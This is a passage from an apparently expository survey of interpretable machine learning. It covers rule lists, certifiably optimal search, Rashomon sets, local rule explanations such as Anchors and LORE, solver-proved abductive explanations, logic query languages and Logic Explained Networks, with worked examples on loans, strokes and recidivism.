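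Letham and colleagues then used the final positions of tic-tac-toe games, where the task is to say whether X won. There are eight ways to get three X's in a row, and the chosen list contained all eight. Its accuracy on new boards was 1.00, compared with 0.90 for CART and 0.99 for a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. But the test favoured the method because they had set λ to 8 and η to 3, matching the eight rules of three conditions in the correct answer.

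The more demanding stroke study covers 12,586 patients from an American Medicaid claims database, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of their diagnosis. Letham and colleagues compared the lists with CHADS₂, a score that doctors calculate by adding points for heart failure, high blood pressure, age, diabetes and earlier strokes. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a patient who had a stroke received a higher estimated risk than one who did not, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

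| Method | AUC | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all sampled lists | 0.775 | 21 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 699 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.05 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 21 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | – |
| CART | 0.704 | 13 |

The single list did better than CART and CHADS₂, the doctors' score, and slightly worse than the random forest. Part of its lead over CHADS₂ may be because the list was trained on patients from the same database as the test patients, while CHADS₂ was a fixed score based on other patients. Repeated runs on different parts of the data produced five lists that shared many conditions. All five had seven lines, more than the prior had favoured.

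The average over all sampled lists matches the random forest, but it isn't human-readable. Letham and colleagues suggest predicting with the average and showing users a few lists as example explanations. Each list is a different classifier from the average, so it could disagree with the prediction it is meant to explain. They don't report how often this happens.

### Faster search and proof of the best list

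Yang, Rudin and Seltzer (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists*, kept the scoring and made the search over 100 times faster. Their program stores which examples each condition covers as a row of bits, and when the list changes, it recalculates only the rules below that change. It also calculates the best score that any list with a given beginning could reach. In tic-tac-toe, lists that began with two particular weak rules could not reach a log posterior above −272.5. The program had already found a list at −105.0, so it could ignore every list with that beginning. But the search is still random and doesn't prove that its final list is the best.

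CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) gives that proof, for a simpler score. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, minimise:

$$R=\text{share of training examples misclassified}+\lambda K$$

*K* is the number of rules, and λ is now a penalty for each rule. The search builds lists from the top, so a mistake made by the first rules stays in every longer list that starts with them, and adding rules only increases the penalty. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.350 and λ is 0.005. If two opening rules already misclassify 34.5% of the examples, any list that starts with them scores at least 0.355, and CORELS can discard all such lists. Once CORELS has scored or excluded every possible list, the best one it found is certain to be optimal.

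On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list that predicts whether a person will face a new charge within two years:

- IF aged 18 to 20 and male, THEN yes
- ELSE IF aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, THEN yes
- ELSE IF more than three prior offences, THEN yes
- ELSE no

All three rules give the same answer, so their order makes no difference, and the list is equivalent to a formula in disjunctive normal form:

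(age_18_20 ∧ male) ∨ (age_21_23 ∧ priors_2_3) ∨ priors_over_3 ↔ new_charge

Each bracket is a sufficient reason by itself, unlike rule 6 in the stroke list. In ten rounds of testing, lists of this kind had an average accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

Finding the best list is usually much quicker than proving that it is best. On records of police stops in New York, with 46 candidate conditions and λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds and took 70 seconds to prove it was best. With λ = 0.0025, which allows longer lists, these times rose to 56 seconds and 27 minutes.

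The certificate applies only to the chosen score, conditions and training data. On the ten photographs with the true species and λ = 0.01, the best list under the CORELS score is "solid belly, then multicoloured breast". It makes three mistakes and scores 0.32, against 0.40 for the empty list. Reversing its two conditions raises the number of mistakes to four. The Bayesian calculation, by contrast, made the empty list four times as probable as the best CORELS list.

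Pellegrina (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, searches a sample of a large dataset and guarantees a nearly optimal list, up to 100 times faster than exact methods. *K* counts rules but not the features inside them, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes exact methods that minimise the total number of literals instead. It is less clear how much optimality improves the rules. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) points out that step-by-step methods are often at or near the optimum when it can be calculated. On the Florida records, Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between CORELS and the other algorithms they tested, including CART.

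### Many lists that fit equally well

Even when a list is certified, other lists may score almost as well. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every classifier of a given kind whose score is close to the best. For the ten photographs, a margin of 0.1 in the CORELS score is wide enough to include all five lists.

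Yang and colleagues found a clear case in tic-tac-toe, where training on three overlapping parts of the data produced three different lists. One contains the eight ways for X to win. Another contains the eight ways for O to win and defaults to "X won" if none applies. The third mixes lines of X's and O's with conditions on other squares. All three were almost perfectly accurate on new boards. For a board with three X's in the top row, the first list gives that row as the reason, while the second gives the absence of any line of O's. The second list also misclassifies draws as wins for X, since a drawn board has no line of O's.

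A few methods try to list the whole set of near-optimal models. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) does this for rule lists, but *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports that such methods become much slower as the margin, the number of candidate rules or the permitted length grows. Researchers have made more progress with trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) generates trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after any number. *ArborEnum* handles continuous measurements such as age without fixing the cut-offs beforehand. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) proves that a modified tree search finds every near-optimal rule list up to a chosen length, plus some extra candidates. *Falling Trees* (2026) samples good falling rule lists, in which the risk must decrease from each rule to the next.

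We know why a rule list makes each prediction, because its rules produce the predictions. However, the Rashomon effect undermines conclusions about the world drawn from the list. A doctor who sees a narrowed carotid artery in the stroke list can't conclude that predicting strokes equally well requires that feature. A feature missing from the list may still be relevant, since another list may use it.

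In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) regards this variety as an advantage. If many lists are equally accurate, an expert can choose the one that makes most sense, or add requirements without losing accuracy. Rudin notes that other researchers disagree. The same freedom would let an organisation choose the list whose reasons look most acceptable to the public. For stable predictions, Letham and colleagues recommend averaging over all lists, which again gives up readability.

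### Whether learning a rule list counts as lifting

Learning a rule list from patient records is not lifting, and neither is learning a decision tree from labelled photographs, although Barbiero and colleagues cite Bayesian Rule Lists as an attempt at lifting.

A list trained on a classifier's answers, as in the last column of the bird table, would be a surrogate for the classifier. Competing lists would then be a more serious problem, because two lists could have the same fidelity but give different reasons for the classifier's answers.

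### Rudin's case against explaining opaque classifiers

Rudin advises using readable classifiers for high-stakes decisions, partly because separate explanations of opaque classifiers can't be fully faithful. If an explanation matched the classifier exactly, it could replace the classifier, so an explanation that is needed alongside it must be wrong somewhere. When an explanation agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a particular case is in the other 10%. This argument assumes that an exact copy would be readable. The 128 rules that copied the parity network were exact but still hard to read, so a separate explanation may be useful because it is shorter. However, a shorter explanation will usually be less faithful, which is Rudin's main concern.

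A surrogate can also match a classifier's predictions and still misrepresent how it makes them. Most classifiers that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Because race is correlated with these features in the data, a surrogate could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used race.

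Rudin also disputes the belief that readable classifiers are less accurate. For tables of data with meaningful features, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence for this because, by Rudin's account, experts designed COMPAS and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Random forests are a better test, and on the Florida records they were no more accurate than CORELS. On the stroke data, however, the single list chosen had an AUC 0.018 lower than the random forest's.

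Rudin attributes the good results to the Rashomon effect. If a dataset allows many accurate classifiers, at least one is probably simple. She presents this as a theory, not a proof. She also proposes a possible government rule that would bar the use of opaque classifiers for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists.

Rule lists are hard to apply to photographs, which come without meaningful features. Rudin accepts that a short rule about pixels makes no sense. Concept detectors could supply predicates such as *black_wing*, but a list built on them would be exact only about the detectors' outputs, and the output for *black_wing* may depend on the bird's head instead of its wings.

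For images, Rudin suggests a prototype network, which compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. The explanation is built into the network, but it consists of heat maps and matching image patches, so it is still a semantic explanation in Barbiero and colleagues' terms.

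## Rules for a single prediction, sampled or proved

As Rudin objected, a surrogate's overall fidelity doesn't show whether it matches the classifier in a particular case. Some methods therefore explain one prediction at a time. They look for a few facts about the input that are enough to determine the prediction, and they ignore inputs that don't share those facts. Anchors and LORE, both from 2018, test their rules on samples of inputs. Other methods prove that a rule holds for every possible input by using a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints.

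An invented bank makes it possible to compare them. Its classifier looks at four yes-or-no features and follows this formula:

approved ↔ stable_job ∧ (owns_house ∨ (earlier_loan ∧ ¬criminal_record))

Ana has a stable job, a house, an earlier loan and no criminal record, so the classifier approves her application. Anchors and LORE submit made-up applications to the classifier and record its decisions, without using the formula.

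### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed Anchors to fix a weakness of LIME, whose weights don't show how far from the original input they still apply. An anchor is a conjunction *A* of conditions that the input satisfies. Its precision is the probability that the classifier gives the same answer to another input that satisfies them:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=P_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\big(f(z)=f(x)\big)$$

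Here *x* is Ana's application, *f* is the classifier, and *D*(·|*A*) is the distribution of altered applications that satisfy *A*. Precision is therefore fidelity measured only on the inputs that the rule covers. Because the program can only estimate it from samples, a rule qualifies as an anchor if:

$$P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The threshold τ is often 0.95, and δ is the accepted risk of error. Among the rules that qualify, Anchors searches for the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of inputs drawn from *D* that satisfy its conditions.

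To sample from a table, the program keeps the values named in the rule and draws the others from the data. Knab and colleagues list Anchors and LORE among the variants of LIME and note that the conditions can also be superpixels, or patches of an image. For a photograph, the program keeps some patches and covers the rest with another picture, so the resulting rule consists of unnamed patches.

Suppose 70% of the bank's applicants have a stable job, 60% own a house, 90% have had an earlier loan and 95% have no criminal record, and that these features are independent. The table gives the precision and coverage of four rules as percentages.

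| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 94.2 | 70.0 |
| Stable job, owns house | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| Stable job, earlier loan | 98.0 | 63.0 |
| Stable job, no criminal record | 96.0 | 66.5 |

Anchors uses a beam search, which keeps the few most precise rules at each length and extends each of them by one condition. No single condition reaches a threshold of 95%. If the search keeps three rules at a time, it finds three pairs that do, and it returns the pair with the highest coverage:

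stable_job ∧ ¬criminal_record → approved

Longer rules would cover fewer applicants, so the search stops. With a threshold of 90%, the rule would have been "stable job" alone.

The program has to estimate these precisions by sampling, so it must choose which rules to sample. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Anchors keeps an upper and a lower bound on each rule's precision and spends new samples on the rules that are hardest to rank. Rules with precision close to the threshold take more samples to confirm. By a standard bound, 59 samples without an exception show with 95% confidence that a rule's precision is above 95%. If only 96% of the samples agree, showing this takes about 2,660 samples.

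Ana's anchor has exceptions. The classifier rejects people with a stable job and no criminal record if they have neither a house nor an earlier loan. These exceptions make up 4% of the applicants the rule covers.

### LORE

LORE, short for local rule-based explanations, is the method by Guidotti and colleagues that extracts a rule from a local surrogate. It uses a genetic algorithm to create inputs similar to the one being explained. The algorithm starts with copies of Ana's application, recombines and randomly changes their answers, and keeps the fittest applications in each generation. For half of the population, fitness is:

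$$\mathrm{fitness}(z)=[f(z)=f(x)]+\big(1-d(x,z)\big)-[z=x]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. The fittest applications are close to Ana's and get the same answer, but aren't identical to hers. For the other half, the first bracket equals 1 when the answer is different. LORE therefore gets examples from both sides of the nearest boundary between approval and refusal, even if purely random changes would rarely lead to a refusal.

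LORE then trains a decision tree on these neighbours, with the classifier's answers as labels. The rule explaining Ana's result is her path through the tree. Paths that end in the opposite answer give counterfactual rules, which describe what would have to be different for her to be refused. LORE keeps those with the fewest conditions Ana doesn't already meet.

Suppose the neighbours are the ten possible applicants who differ from Ana in one or two answers. The classifier approves four of them and refuses six. If the tree chooses its tests by Gini impurity, it tests for a stable job first and then for a house. Stopping there gives three rules:

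- stable_job ∧ owns_house → approved
- ¬stable_job → refused
- stable_job ∧ ¬owns_house → refused

The rule for approval is correct for every possible applicant. The other two are counterfactual rules, which would lead Ana to conclude that she would be refused if she lost either her job or her house. She would be wrong about the house, because the classifier would still approve her because of her earlier loan and clean record. The tree matches the classifier on all ten neighbours except Ana without a house. A tree that also tested for the loan and the criminal record would avoid this mistake.

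A second run of the genetic algorithm can produce different neighbours and so a different rule. In their 2024 successor to LORE, Guidotti and colleagues train several trees on separate neighbourhoods and merge them into one, which makes the rules more stable. They also look for counterfactual rules that a person could act on, unlike one that requires the person to become younger.

### Abductive explanations

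An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that forces the classifier's answer whatever the other features are. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, define it as a set *X* of features for which this sentence is true:

$$\forall x\,\Big(\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\;\rightarrow\; f(x)=c\Big)$$

Here *v* is the input to be explained and *c* is the classifier's output for *v*. The quantifier covers every combination of feature values, whether or not it appears in the data. *X* must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from *X* makes the sentence false. Such a rule has 100% fidelity on the inputs it covers.

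The simplest way to find one is a deletion algorithm. It starts with all the features of the input and tries to remove them one at a time. For each removal, a solver looks for an input that has the remaining values but gets a different answer. If there is none, the feature stays out. For Ana, the steps might be:

1. Remove the house. The other three values still force an approval, so the house stays out.
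2. Remove the job. The classifier would refuse an applicant without a stable job, so the job goes back in.
3. Remove the earlier loan. The classifier would refuse an applicant with neither a house nor an earlier loan, so the loan goes back in.
4. Remove the criminal record. The classifier would refuse an applicant with a record and no house, so "no criminal record" goes back in.

The result is:

stable_job ∧ earlier_loan ∧ ¬criminal_record → approved

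If the algorithm tries removing the criminal record and the loan before the house, it arrives at stable_job ∧ owns_house → approved instead. Both explanations are minimal, since no condition can be removed from either, but only the one with the house is the shortest possible. The algorithm needs one solver call per feature and doesn't guarantee the shortest explanation.

Yu and colleagues also define contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of features whose values would have to change for the answer to change. Ana has three: the job alone, the house together with the earlier loan, and the house together with the criminal record. The house alone isn't one of them, so LORE's counterfactual rule is wrong. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, which lets algorithms compute one kind from the other.

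A solver needs more access than Anchors or LORE, because somebody has to translate the whole classifier into constraints. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees and choose the class with the highest total. Each path through a tree becomes an implication. In an example that classifies animals, one tree tests whether the animal has a tail:

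- tail → r₁ = −0.0547
- ¬tail → r₁ = 0.0079

The variable r₁ is the tree's contribution to the score of one class. Further constraints add up the contributions for each class and compare the totals. The solver can then reason about all possible animals without listing them.

### Solver checks of Anchors rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe an anchor as a rule that fixes the prediction locally, so that changes to the other feature values "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that if this were true, anchors should pass the test for an abductive explanation. Ana's anchor would fail because a solver would find a counterexample in the applicant who has a stable job and no criminal record, but no house or earlier loan.

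Ignatiev and colleagues ran this test on boosted trees trained on five datasets. They called a rule optimistic if the solver could find an input that satisfied the rule but got a different prediction. More than 99% of the Anchors rules were optimistic on two datasets, more than 80% on two others, and 3.0% on the fifth. They also tested LIME's explanations, and neither method consistently produced fewer optimistic explanations than the other.

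One of their examples concerns a pit viper, which the boosted trees correctly classify as a reptile. Anchors gave this rule:

¬hair ∧ ¬milk ∧ ¬toothed ∧ ¬fins → reptile

A toad also has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, but the same classifier calls it an amphibian. The toad was in the original dataset, so the solver wasn't needed to find this exception. The proved explanation has six conditions instead of four:

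¬feathers ∧ ¬milk ∧ backbone ∧ ¬fins ∧ legs = 0 ∧ tail → reptile

Ignatiev and colleagues built XPlainer, a tool that finds such explanations. It can also shorten a rule by removing unnecessary conditions, and repair an optimistic rule by adding conditions. For example, adding *earlier_loan* to Ana's anchor gives one of her two abductive explanations. For these boosted trees, XPlainer took about as long as LIME and Anchors.

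### Likely inputs and possible inputs

The high failure rates are compatible with Anchors' formal guarantee. With a threshold of 95%, the guarantee allows exceptions for up to 5% of the inputs that a rule covers, while the solver rejects a rule for a single exception. Ana's anchor covers four possible combinations of answers, and the classifier refuses one of them. That combination accounts for only 4% of the applicants, because few people have neither a house nor an earlier loan.

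Some of the solver's exceptions may also be impossible. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that uses census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The abductive explanation for one man includes the facts that he has a high-school education, is married, works in sales and has the relationship status "husband". "Married" is included because the solver would otherwise have to consider unmarried husbands, and the classifier gives some of them a different answer.

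To exclude such cases, Yu and colleagues add background knowledge φ to the definition:

$$\forall x\,\Big(\varphi(x)\wedge\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\;\rightarrow\; f(x)=c\Big)$$

If φ contains the rule that husbands are married, the explanation no longer needs "married". A contrastive explanation that consisted of marital status alone also disappears, because it depended on an unmarried husband. Yu and colleagues found that the measured correctness of Anchors, LIME and a similar method called SHAP can improve significantly when the solver excludes such impossible inputs.

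The background knowledge can be wrong. Yu and colleagues extract it automatically by looking for rules that have no exceptions in the training data. In the six example rows in their paper, every woman is a wife, so "female → wife" would count as a rule. A larger dataset would contain exceptions to this rule, but other coincidental rules could remain. Their method therefore lists the background rules each explanation relied on, so a person can check them.

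Sampling doesn't guarantee realistic inputs either. If a program draws each feature separately, it can create an unmarried husband, just as a solver can. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that the builder of a classifier can exploit unrealistic samples to manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations. Their biased classifier detected the artificial inputs and made unbiased predictions for them, so the explanations didn't reveal the bias.

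An anchor's precision also depends on the distribution its samples are drawn from. If the bank opened a branch for students, far more applicants would have neither a house nor an earlier loan, and the precision of Ana's anchor would drop. Her abductive explanations would still hold, because they don't depend on who applies.

### The cost of proofs

Proofs are practical for some kinds of classifier but take a great deal of computation for others. Ignatiev and colleagues found that computing explanations was far more efficient for their boosted trees than for an earlier encoding of neural networks. Yu and colleagues worked with boosted trees, rule lists and binarized neural networks, whose weights can take only two values.

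The deletion algorithm makes a solver call for each pixel, so the number of pixels alone makes it slow for image classifiers. At one second per call, explaining a photograph of 50,176 pixels would take about 14 hours, and each call can take much longer for a large network.

Researchers can reduce the computation needed by proving a weaker guarantee. VeriX, which Min Wu and colleagues presented in 2023, guarantees an image network's answer only as long as the pixels not listed in the explanation change by no more than a small fixed amount. This covers slight changes in brightness, but not a different background behind a bird.

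Explanations also tend to get longer when they must hold without exception, as with the pit viper. A proof doesn't supply a vocabulary either. If the features are pixels, the proved rule is a conjunction of pixel values, which has the same problems of length and meaning as the literal translation of a heat map. If the features are the outputs of concept detectors, the proof covers only the step from those outputs to the class.

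### Questions to a classifier in first-order logic

The definition of an abductive explanation is itself a sentence of first-order logic about the classifier's behaviour. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduces FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic, a language for writing many such sentences. A user writes a question as a formula, and a program checks whether the formula is true of the classifier.

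The variables in FOIL stand for inputs, including partial inputs in which some features have no value, written ⊥. With the features in the order job, house, loan and criminal record, Ana is (1, 1, 1, 0). Her anchor is the partial input (1, ⊥, ⊥, 0). The language has two basic predicates:

- Pos(x) means that x is a complete input and the classifier accepts it.
- x ⊆ y means that y has the same value as x wherever x has one.

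The predicates are true or false in a structure whose objects are all the complete and partial inputs. Four features give 3⁴ = 81 objects, and 100 features give about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so a practical program has to evaluate formulas without building the structure.

Arenas and colleagues use a bank with seven features, the fifth and sixth of which record whether applicants have children and whether they are married. This formula asks whether the classifier accepts anyone who is married and has no children:

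∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x)

Another formula, used to test for bias, is true if two applicants who differ only in protected features, such as gender or marital status, get different answers.

Abductive explanations take two steps. One formula states that the partial input y is sufficient to explain the answer for x:

SR(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z ((y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z)))

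Full(x) means that x has a value for every feature. The last part requires every complete input that agrees with y to get the same answer as x. The other formula adds that no smaller part of y is sufficient:

MSR(x, y) = SR(x, y) ∧ ∀z ((z ⊆ y ∧ SR(x, z)) → z = y)

If x is Ana, MSR is true when y is either of her two abductive explanations, (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) or (1, ⊥, 1, 0). Her anchor, (1, ⊥, ⊥, 0), doesn't satisfy even SR, because it covers (1, 0, 0, 0), which the classifier rejects.

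Unlike most rules in explainable AI, FOIL formulas make full use of first-order logic, because they compare several inputs and mix "for every" with "there is". But these formulas express questions, and the explanation a bank customer would read is still a short conjunction without quantifiers.

Some questions are hard to answer even for decision trees. Arenas and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a partial input can be completed so that the tree accepts the result and would still accept it after a change to any single feature. But formulas that use only "there is", or only "for every", can be evaluated in polynomial time.

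They tested a program for these easier formulas on decision trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features. On a laptop-class processor with 2 GB of memory, the program averaged 0.213 seconds over 60 random formulas and never took more than 2.5 seconds. They also wrote 20 realistic questions about trees trained on student records, including whether any student aged 18 or under who is male or has internet at home gets good grades. The program took less than a second per question.

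### ExplAIner and the shortest explanation

FOIL can express that an explanation is minimal but not that it is the shortest. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove that no FOIL formula identifies the shortest abductive explanations for every decision tree. For example, a tree might accept an input if its first *n* features are all 1 or its last *p* features are all 1. When every feature is 1, there are two abductive explanations, the first *n* features and the last *p*. The last *p* are a shortest explanation if *p* equals *n*, but not if *p* is *n* + 1. A formula with a fixed number of nested quantifiers can count only up to a limit, so when *n* is large enough, it gives the same result in both cases.

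Their new language, ExplAIner, adds a predicate that compares how many features have a value. Writing z ≺ y when z has fewer values than y, they define a shortest explanation as:

mAXp(x, y) = wAXp(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ≺ y → ¬wAXp(x, z))

The predicate wAXp means the same as SR. For Ana, only (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) satisfies the formula, because her other explanation has three values.

ExplAIner also restricts how formulas can combine quantifiers, which limits the number of calls to a SAT solver needed to evaluate them. A SAT solver decides whether a propositional formula can be true. This problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers handle many large cases. Any fixed ExplAIner formula needs only a fixed number of calls, however large the classifier is. FOIL has no such limit. Under standard assumptions, some FOIL formulas can't be evaluated with any polynomial number of calls, even on decision trees.

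The guarantee for ExplAIner requires a fast way to check whether the classifier accepts every completion of a partial input, and whether it rejects every completion. Decision trees meet this condition because a program only has to look at the leaves that the partial input can still reach. Certain logical circuits also meet it, but neural networks in general do not, unless P = NP.

Checking a proposed explanation can be easier than finding one, so Arenas and colleagues define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, for finding them. The program uses the solver to find any sufficient explanation, then a better one, and repeats until no better one exists. For Ana it might find (1, ⊥, 1, 0), then (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥), and then stop. The search takes a polynomial number of solver calls. Users can define "better" themselves, for instance by ignoring gender, and can request one explanation that covers two people.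 An applicant who matches Ana except for having no house shares her longer explanation, but not her shorter one.

*EXPLAINER* contains proofs but no running times. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) reports timings for an earlier version of the language that works only on decision trees. The paper's program answered questions within seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. It handles all the types of explanation the paper discusses, but not every formula of the language, because the general algorithm is too slow to use. It also requires yes-or-no features and two classes.

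They demonstrated it on trees with 500 leaves that classify images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 black or white pixels. Changing a single pixel to white changed the tree's answer for one image of a 3, but the answer for an image of an 8 stayed the same even with every pixel reversed.

They also computed a shortest explanation for an image that a tree had classified as a 1. The explanation is a conjunction of pixel values, which the solver proved was enough to guarantee that classification. They displayed it as a picture with the relevant pixels highlighted in white and red. They concluded from the picture, not from the proof, that the tree had learned to detect a slanted stripe of white pixels surrounded by black.

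## Logic Explained Networks

Solvers can quickly prove rules about decision trees, but most neural networks are too large for them. Ciravegna and colleagues instead trained a neural network, which they call a Logic Explained Network (LEN), so that its behaviour is easy to write as a formula. They posted the work in 2021, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2023. The figures below come from the 2021 version.

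### From concept scores to a formula

A LEN takes *k* numbers between 0 and 1 and returns *r* numbers between 0 and 1:

$$f:[0,1]^k\to[0,1]^r$$

Each input to a Logic Explained Network is the score of a named concept, such as *black_wing*, and each output is the score of a class. For photographs, a separate detector must supply the concept scores. Columns in a data table can serve as concepts directly once someone has turned them into yes-or-no features. For example, Ciravegna and colleagues split blood pressure into five concepts, from very low to very high.

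After training, a program runs the examples through the network and rounds every input and output to 0 or 1, usually with a cut-off of 0.5. The rounded values form an empirical truth table, with a column for each concept and a final column for the network's answer rather than the true label, so the table describes the network.

Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. Suppose a LEN has learned XOR and receives these two inputs:

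| Concept scores | c₁ | c₂ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row with the answer 1 becomes a conjunction, in which a concept with the value 0 appears with a NOT. The first row gives ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ and the second gives c₁ ∧ ¬c₂. Joining them with OR gives the formula for the class:

xor ↔ (¬c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂)

Another example with the scores (0.1, 0.9) would round to the same values as the first row, so it wouldn't make the formula longer. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure, can also simplify formulas, such as by shortening (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) to *nose*.

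With real data, the class formula usually omits some of the conjunctions. The method in *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2023) considers the most frequent conjunctions and adds one only if it makes the formula more accurate on validation examples. The resulting formula is a better classifier but possibly a worse explanation, because the method leaves out conjunctions that lower the formula's accuracy by reproducing the network's mistakes.

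### Three losses and the formulas they aim at

A neural network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the desired ones. Ciravegna and colleagues give three losses, each for a different kind of formula. In these equations, *y* is 1 if example *c* belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't, and *f* is the network's score for the class:

$$L_{\to}=\sum_c\max\{0,\,y-f\},\qquad L_{\leftarrow}=\sum_c\max\{0,\,f-y\}$$

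$$L_{\leftrightarrow}=-\sum_c\big[\,y\ln f+(1-y)\ln(1-f)\,\big]$$

If φ is the formula from the truth table, the losses aim at these sentences:

| Loss | What it penalises | Name | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L→ | Low scores for members of the class | IF rule | ∀c (y(c) → φ(c)) |
| L← | High scores for non-members | Only IF rule | ∀c (φ(c) → y(c)) |
| L↔ | Both | IFF rule | ∀c (y(c) ↔ φ(c)) |

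Ciravegna and colleagues' names for the rules are confusing. Their "IF rule" runs from the class to the formula, so it gives a necessary condition, such as "if the bird is a grosbeak, its breast is multicoloured". Their "Only IF rule" runs from the features to the class, like the IF-THEN rules in decision trees and rule lists.

L→ and L← both have trivial solutions, since a network that always outputs 1 makes L→ zero and one that always outputs 0 makes L← zero. Training with either loss therefore needs an extra restriction, such as a fixed bias in the network. In their classification experiments, Ciravegna and colleagues used only L↔, the standard cross-entropy loss.

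### Classifying, imitating and clustering

A Logic Explained Network (LEN) can be the classifier itself, trained on the true labels, or it can imitate another classifier by training on that classifier's predictions. In the second case, the formula extracted from the LEN can misdescribe the other classifier because the LEN imitates it poorly or because the formula does not match the LEN.

LENs can also group examples without any labels. Training then minimises:

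$$L_{MI}=-H(E)+H(E\mid C)$$

*H*(*E*) is large when the clusters are similar in size, and *H*(*E* | *C*) is small when the network confidently assigns each example to one cluster. The resulting formula describes what the members of a cluster have in common.

Ciravegna and colleagues tested clustering on handwritten digits, with twelve concepts as inputs: the ten digits, "even" and "odd". The best variant produced two clusters that matched the even and odd digits 99.9% of the time, and its formulas contained only the concepts "even" and "odd". This was an easy test, because those concepts were among the inputs.

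### Three ways to keep formulas short

A conjunction of 100 concepts is hard to read, so training also has to make the network depend on only a few of them. All three standard LENs use an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of some or all of the network's weights to the loss and pushes unimportant weights towards zero. They differ in how they then prune, or remove, connections.

The ψ (psi) network prunes each unit separately to a fixed number of incoming connections, usually between two and nine, so each hidden unit has its own short formula. For XOR, one hidden unit might compute ¬c₁ ∧ c₂, another c₁ ∧ ¬c₂, and the output unit would join them with OR. A person can read the whole network this way, but the heavy pruning makes the network less accurate, and the errors of the separate formulas add up.

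The μ (mu) network prunes only the inputs. It scores each concept by the size of the weights connecting that concept to the first hidden layer, divided by the largest such value, and drops concepts that score below 0.5. Training then continues with the remaining concepts. The network as a whole has a formula, but its individual hidden units do not.

The ReLU network keeps all its connections. Its hidden units output zero whenever their input is negative, so for any one example some units are active and the others can be ignored. The active units together compute a weighted sum of the concepts:

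$$f(c)=\sigma\big(\hat W^{(c)}c+\hat b^{(c)}\big)$$

The weights *Ŵ* depend on the example *c*, and σ is the function that produces the final score. Pruning leaves only the concepts with the largest weights in the explanation of that example. It doesn't change the network, so it loses no accuracy. However, explanations of two examples of the same class can contain different concepts, which makes the class formula longer and less reliable.

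### The entropy-based layer

A μ network uses the same concepts for every class, but identifying a duck takes different concepts from identifying a hummingbird. Ciravegna and colleagues addressed this by training a separate small network for each class. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) replaced the first layer with one that has separate weights for each class and learns which concepts that class needs.

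For a given class, let γⱼ be the sum of the absolute weights leaving concept *j*. The layer turns these sums into shares that add up to 1, then divides by the largest share:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}},\qquad \tilde\alpha_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{\max_u\alpha_u}$$

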